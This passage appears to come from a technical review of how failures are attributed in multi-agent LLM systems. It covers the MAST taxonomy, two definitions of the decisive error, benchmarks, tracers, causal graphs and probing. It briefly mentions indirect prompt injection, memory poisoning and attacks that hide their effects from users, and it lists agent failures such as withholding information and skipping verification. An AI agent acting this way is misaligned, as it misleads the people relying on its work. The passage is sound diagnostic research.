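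In a study of three agent systems, about half of the failures came from components that browsed the web, handled data or edited code. Planners and orchestrators caused another 18% to 29%. An orchestrator's mistake, such as giving a job to the wrong agent, may do no visible damage until other agents have acted on it.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Developers can start by classifying what went wrong. The most widely used scheme is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). The paper derives 14 failure modes from a close reading of 150 traces, or logs of runs. Human annotators agreed well on these modes, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then helped label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

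| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
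| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Some of these modes are also common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' traces and found repeated steps in 71% of failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For Kimi-K2, it appeared in 83% and 43%. A developer who treated every repeated step as a fault would therefore often be blaming normal exploration.

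It is also hard to tell from a failure mode where the bad information came from. Indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and invented facts would need very different repairs, but *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, links all three to the same failure mode, drifting from the task.

MAST also reflects the systems it was drawn from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Teams of such agents have other problems. For example, one agent may never discover what another can do.

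Finding rare failures requires reading many traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a newer taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 17 of its broad categories but only 81% of its 26 specific failure types. Samples of 2,000 runs contained 99% of the specific types. A team that reads 50 logs can learn the main ways its system fails but will miss some of the unusual ones.

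### Two definitions of the decisive error

To find the cause of a single run, researchers look for its "decisive error", which they define in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have reversed the outcome:

$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \text{correcting step } i \text{ makes the run succeed} \,\}$$

Under the second, it is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

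$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails} \,\}$$

In the calendar run, step 9 meets the first definition, because the assistant would have saved the right date if it had noted 28 March there. Step 14 meets the second, because until then the assistant could have reread the two e-mails and corrected its note. Step 3, when the wrong date entered the context, meets neither definition, because opening the thread was part of the job.

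The repair depends on which step a developer blames. A developer who blames step 9 might teach the assistant to compare dates, while one who blames step 14 might keep the e-mails accessible after compaction. One who blames step 3 might mark old threads as outdated before the assistant reads them.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the first definition, and Chen and colleagues use the second. Under the second, when a later agent has the job of catching an early mistake, the decisive error is the step at which that agent misses it. If the calendar system had a checker that read the e-mails at step 12 and approved the wrong note, and no later step could still catch the mistake, step 12 would become the decisive error even though the assistant had made the same mistake as before.

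The first definition sometimes gives no answer. If a run has both a wrong date and a wrong calendar, correcting only one does not save it. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but this requires a measure of partial success. The second definition always gives an answer, because failure is inevitable by the last step of a failed run. However, it is hard to apply literally to a language model, which nearly always has some small chance of recovering, so annotators have to judge when recovery has become too unlikely to count.

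### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive errors in Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 58 of the runs, which average 29 steps. The other 126 runs average 9 steps and come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each task.

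Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of searching a log:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** it reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search:** it decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. Part of this gap exists because a log contains fewer agents than steps, which makes the agent easier to guess. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason if that agent acted several times. Knowing that the orchestrator was responsible is of limited use to a developer when it acted at fifteen steps.

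Newer models do much better with the same kind of prompting, but they still miss the right step about half the time or more. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on parts of Who&When. On the short logs, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of cases. On the long logs, Claude Opus 4.8 was best at identifying the step, at 39.3%, and Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of cases.

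### Constraint checks and trained tracers

Several methods give the diagnosing model more help than a prompt. AgentRx, described by Huo and colleagues, first asks a language model to write constraints that a correct run should satisfy. It then checks every step against every constraint and gives a judge a list of violations with their step numbers. In the calendar task, one constraint might be that a saved deadline must match the latest message about the contract. The note at step 9 would violate this constraint. The judge then has much less text to reason about, but the method depends on a person or model thinking of the right constraint.

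Another approach is to train a model specifically to trace failures. The main obstacle is the shortage of labelled examples, since experts have to read every log. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASCon* that AgenTracer, one of the best-known trained tracers, generates its own labels by replaying failed runs with corrections to find which correction changes the outcome, and by inserting faults into runs at known positions.

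On the TracerTraj collection, AgenTracer identified the step that caused the failure in 22.4% of runs, while Jiang and colleagues' own model, ASCon, reached 63.3%. ASCon represents a run as a graph. For each step, it separates the influence of earlier steps from the evidence in later ones, because earlier steps show whether an error was reasonable and later steps show what damage it did.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, found a way to score steps without any such labels. They compare an agent's model after reinforcement learning, $\pi$, with its earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

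$$A(s, a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is everything in the context so far, $a$ is the next token, and $\beta$ is a positive constant from training. If reinforcement learning made a token less likely, its score is negative, which suggests that the token leads away from success. The average score over a step can point to a likely error. On Who&When, the method was nearly as accurate as one trained for the task. It requires the token probabilities of both versions, which companies rarely release for their best models.

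### Causal graphs and error propagation

A log lists steps in order, but the step before an error is often unrelated to it. Graph methods therefore try to record which steps depended on which. Wang and colleagues link an earlier step to a later one only if a language model judges that the later step would not have occurred without the earlier one, and that the earlier one would plausibly have been enough to cause it.

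In the calendar run, the link from the old thread (step 3) to the wrong note (step 9) passes both tests. The link from the lawyer's message fails because the assistant could have written the same note without that message. However, if two old e-mails had both given 14 March, neither would have been necessary, so the graph could omit both.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and follow the error through the graph. Their method, EMFA, works in five stages:

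1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from earlier ones.
3. It traces that information backwards from the failure, then moves forwards again and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
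4. It selects at most two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops.
5. A language model judges which suspect's correction would have saved the run.

The fifth stage relies on judgement, and EMFA does not rerun anything. The table gives results on Who&When with the correct answer to each task withheld from the methods. CHIEF is another method that builds a causal graph and uses it to rank suspected causes.

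| Method | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Prompting, all at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the short logs, prompting found the step that caused the failure less often than random choice did. Tracing dependencies clearly helps, but the table doesn't show which graph method is best. EMFA leads CHIEF by only two of the 58 runs on the long logs, and some of the other methods' figures come from their own papers.

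The underlying model also matters. EMFA used GPT-4o for the results in the table. With three newer open models, its step accuracy on the short logs was only about 40%. Without a graph, the recent commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored about as well as EMFA, though on smaller parts of the benchmark. It is unclear how much a graph would improve those models' scores.

When Liao and colleagues removed the search for loops, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the short logs, but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the long logs. Failures in which agents get stuck in loops therefore seem to need separate treatment, at least in some systems.

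### Planted errors and natural errors

Tracing methods find errors that researchers planted far more accurately than natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple tracer that represents each step by its words and short strings of characters, then learns to rank the steps within a run. On 6,257 runs with planted errors, it found the exact step 90.9% of the time. When they trained and tested the same method on 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, it found the step in only 27.1%. ASCon scored about 77% on the planted errors and 18.8% on the natural ones.

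The natural failures had longer logs, averaging 27 steps compared with 6, and far fewer were available for training. The shortage of training data cannot explain the whole drop, because Qwen2.5-14B, which was not trained on either set, also fell from about 62% to 24%.

Planted errors may also leave recognisable traces in the text. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task from their tracer, it still found 86.8% of the planted errors, which it could hardly have done by checking whether the claims were true. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, the tracer found 49.0% of the planted errors across all runs, slightly fewer than the 49.4% found by always choosing the last step. A company should therefore test a tracer on its own failed runs before trusting a published score.

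### Long logs and missing inputs

The faulty step is harder to find in a longer log because there are more steps to choose from and more copies of the error. Wang and colleagues cite results from Who&When in which accuracy in identifying that step averaged about 15% for logs of around 10 steps and fell almost to zero for logs approaching 100. The model diagnosing the failure also has to read a long, noisy context, so context rot can affect it as much as the agent that failed.

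An error's position in the log can also affect how hard it is to find. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues found that their diagnosing agent located 8% of decisive errors in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Early errors in this system often concerned the plan, and their effects appeared only after long searches. The agent's accuracy showed no such trend in the other two systems.

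A longer log is still better if it adds the right kind of information. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent. For every step, it stores the component's full input, including instructions, messages from other agents and tool results. It also stores each system's design and settings. The diagnosing agent could search these records for the parts it needed. The next table shows the agent's accuracy when the researchers removed some of the records.

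| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task, settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the components' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 76%" in finding the step, which is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. The inputs mattered more than the system's design, and both mattered more for naming the step than for naming the component. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 runs in Who&When, which omits the inputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

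With better records, a different search strategy worked best. Reading the full traces all at once found the right step in 28% of runs, compared with 17% for reading them step by step. In Who&When, reading step by step had done best. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step method's growing prompts became too long for the model to use well.

TraceElephant also comes with working copies of the systems, so a diagnosing agent can test a suspected cause by changing a step and rerunning it. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small because the agent mostly replayed single steps. For both figures, the agent had the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy was 26.1% with the records alone and 27.6% with reruns. A developer investigating a complaint often has the correct answer, but an automatic monitoring system usually does not.

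### What models represent about the failing step

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they cannot recognise the error or because they recognise it but do not express it. They studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each step of a log, they recorded the model's internal state at the step's last token. They then trained a linear probe on human labels to separate decisive steps from the others. On new logs, they picked the step that the probe scored highest.

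They also tried to make the models use this information in their answers, with a method they call grafting:

1. They find up to five "locator" heads, the attention heads that most often give the largest share of their attention to the labelled step.
2. They find up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model writes.
3. On a new log, the locator heads vote for a step.
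4. The software changes the writer heads' output to favour that step's number.

The change to a writer head's output $z$ is

$$z \leftarrow z + \beta\, \frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}} \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

where $v$ is the direction that most increases the probability of the chosen number, $z_{\text{last}}$ is the combined output of all the heads in that layer at the last token, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The ratio keeps the change in proportion to the heads' normal output.

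The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models. For prompting, it uses the best of three strategies for each model.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |
| Probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probe and the prompted answers a "knows-but-won't-say gap". Gong similarly found that, on the N-back task, models' internal states contained information that the models hardly used when they decided.

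However, a probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has identified the error. A probe learns from labels, so it can pick up anything that tends to accompany a decisive step, such as its position or typical wording. On the same short logs, Duan and colleagues' tracer reached 37.5% accuracy using only words and characters, without a language model. That matches the weakest probes, so a deeper understanding of the failure could explain only part of the stronger probes' accuracy.

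Grafting is better evidence, because it improved every model's step accuracy by changing how the model answered. But it also relies on labels to choose the heads, and it lowered agent accuracy in some cases. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 points. The gap may also be smaller in the best models. The five commercial models scored 43% to 52% on the short logs with prompting alone, about as high as the probes on small models. Researchers outside the companies cannot probe those models to check whether they also contain information that is missing from their answers.

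### Whether attribution can identify harmful context

Who&When labels each failure with an agent and a step. For the calendar failure, a method with a perfect score would therefore identify only the assistant at step 9. A developer would still have to find out which of the forty e-mails led the assistant to write the wrong date.

TraceElephant comes closer because it stores what each component read. An analyst can tell whether the assistant received only the wrong date or received both dates and chose the wrong one. But its labels also identify only a component and a step. EMFA's graph records what information passed along each link, so a developer could trace that information from the note at step 9 back to the old thread. Liao and colleagues score only the decisive error, though they acknowledge that the chain of errors may have started with a different one.

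A developer who can rerun steps could measure the effect of each piece of context directly. If $C$ is the full context at step 9 and $c_j$ is one e-mail, the e-mail's effect is

$$\Delta_j = P(\text{wrong note} \mid C) - P(\text{wrong note} \mid C \text{ without } c_j)$$

If the assistant writes the wrong date in 80% of reruns with the old thread and 5% without it, the thread raises the error rate by 75 percentage points. With forty e-mails and ten reruns for each version of the context, the test needs 410 runs of that one step. This is practical for a single important failure but not for every failed run.

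The test fails when several texts contain the same error. If ten e-mails quote the old deadline, removing any one of them leaves nine, so none appears to matter. Testing every pair would require 780 versions of the context, and each version would still contain at least eight of those e-mails. It would be more practical to group e-mails that make the same claim and remove them together, but someone has to recognise the claim first.

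Some harmful text is also missing from the log of the failed run. A poisoned note may date from an earlier session, or compaction may have replaced an e-mail with a summary. The records would then need to link each note and summary to its source, much as CaMeL's labels do for the values in a plan. If an attack also hides its effects from the user, people may not realize there is a failure to diagnose.

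### How reliable the labels are

All of these accuracies depend on the human labels being right, but experts often disagree about the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were uncertain about some of their labels. Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the runs independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases and settled on one answer for each, which simplifies scoring but hides the original disagreement.

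*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept three annotators' separate judgments of which steps contributed to each failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one annotator marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one annotator marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it only about 48% of the time. Some disagreement is natural because a run can have more than one cause and annotators could mark more than one step. Still, a method that scores 50% against one annotator's choice may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

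Replacing the annotators with language models does not remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* gave several judge models the same final responses and correct answers, and the judges disagreed about the detailed cause of failure. MAST's much higher agreement of 0.88 is on the type of failure, which may be easier to identify than the step that caused it.

A method can also lose points for using a different definition. In the calendar run, the answer "step 14" would be wrong under Zhang and colleagues' definition but right under Chen and colleagues'. A developer would probably find either answer useful, since both lead to the same part of the log.

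For this reason, a short list of suspect steps may be more useful than a single answer. On the short Who&When logs, which average about nine steps, Duan and colleagues' tracer ranked the labelled step first in 37.5% of runs and in the top three in 77.8%. Picking three steps at random would include the labelled step about 35% of the time, and picking the three whose wording best matched the task included it in 65.9% of runs. Much of the benefit therefore came from allowing three guesses and from simple text matching.
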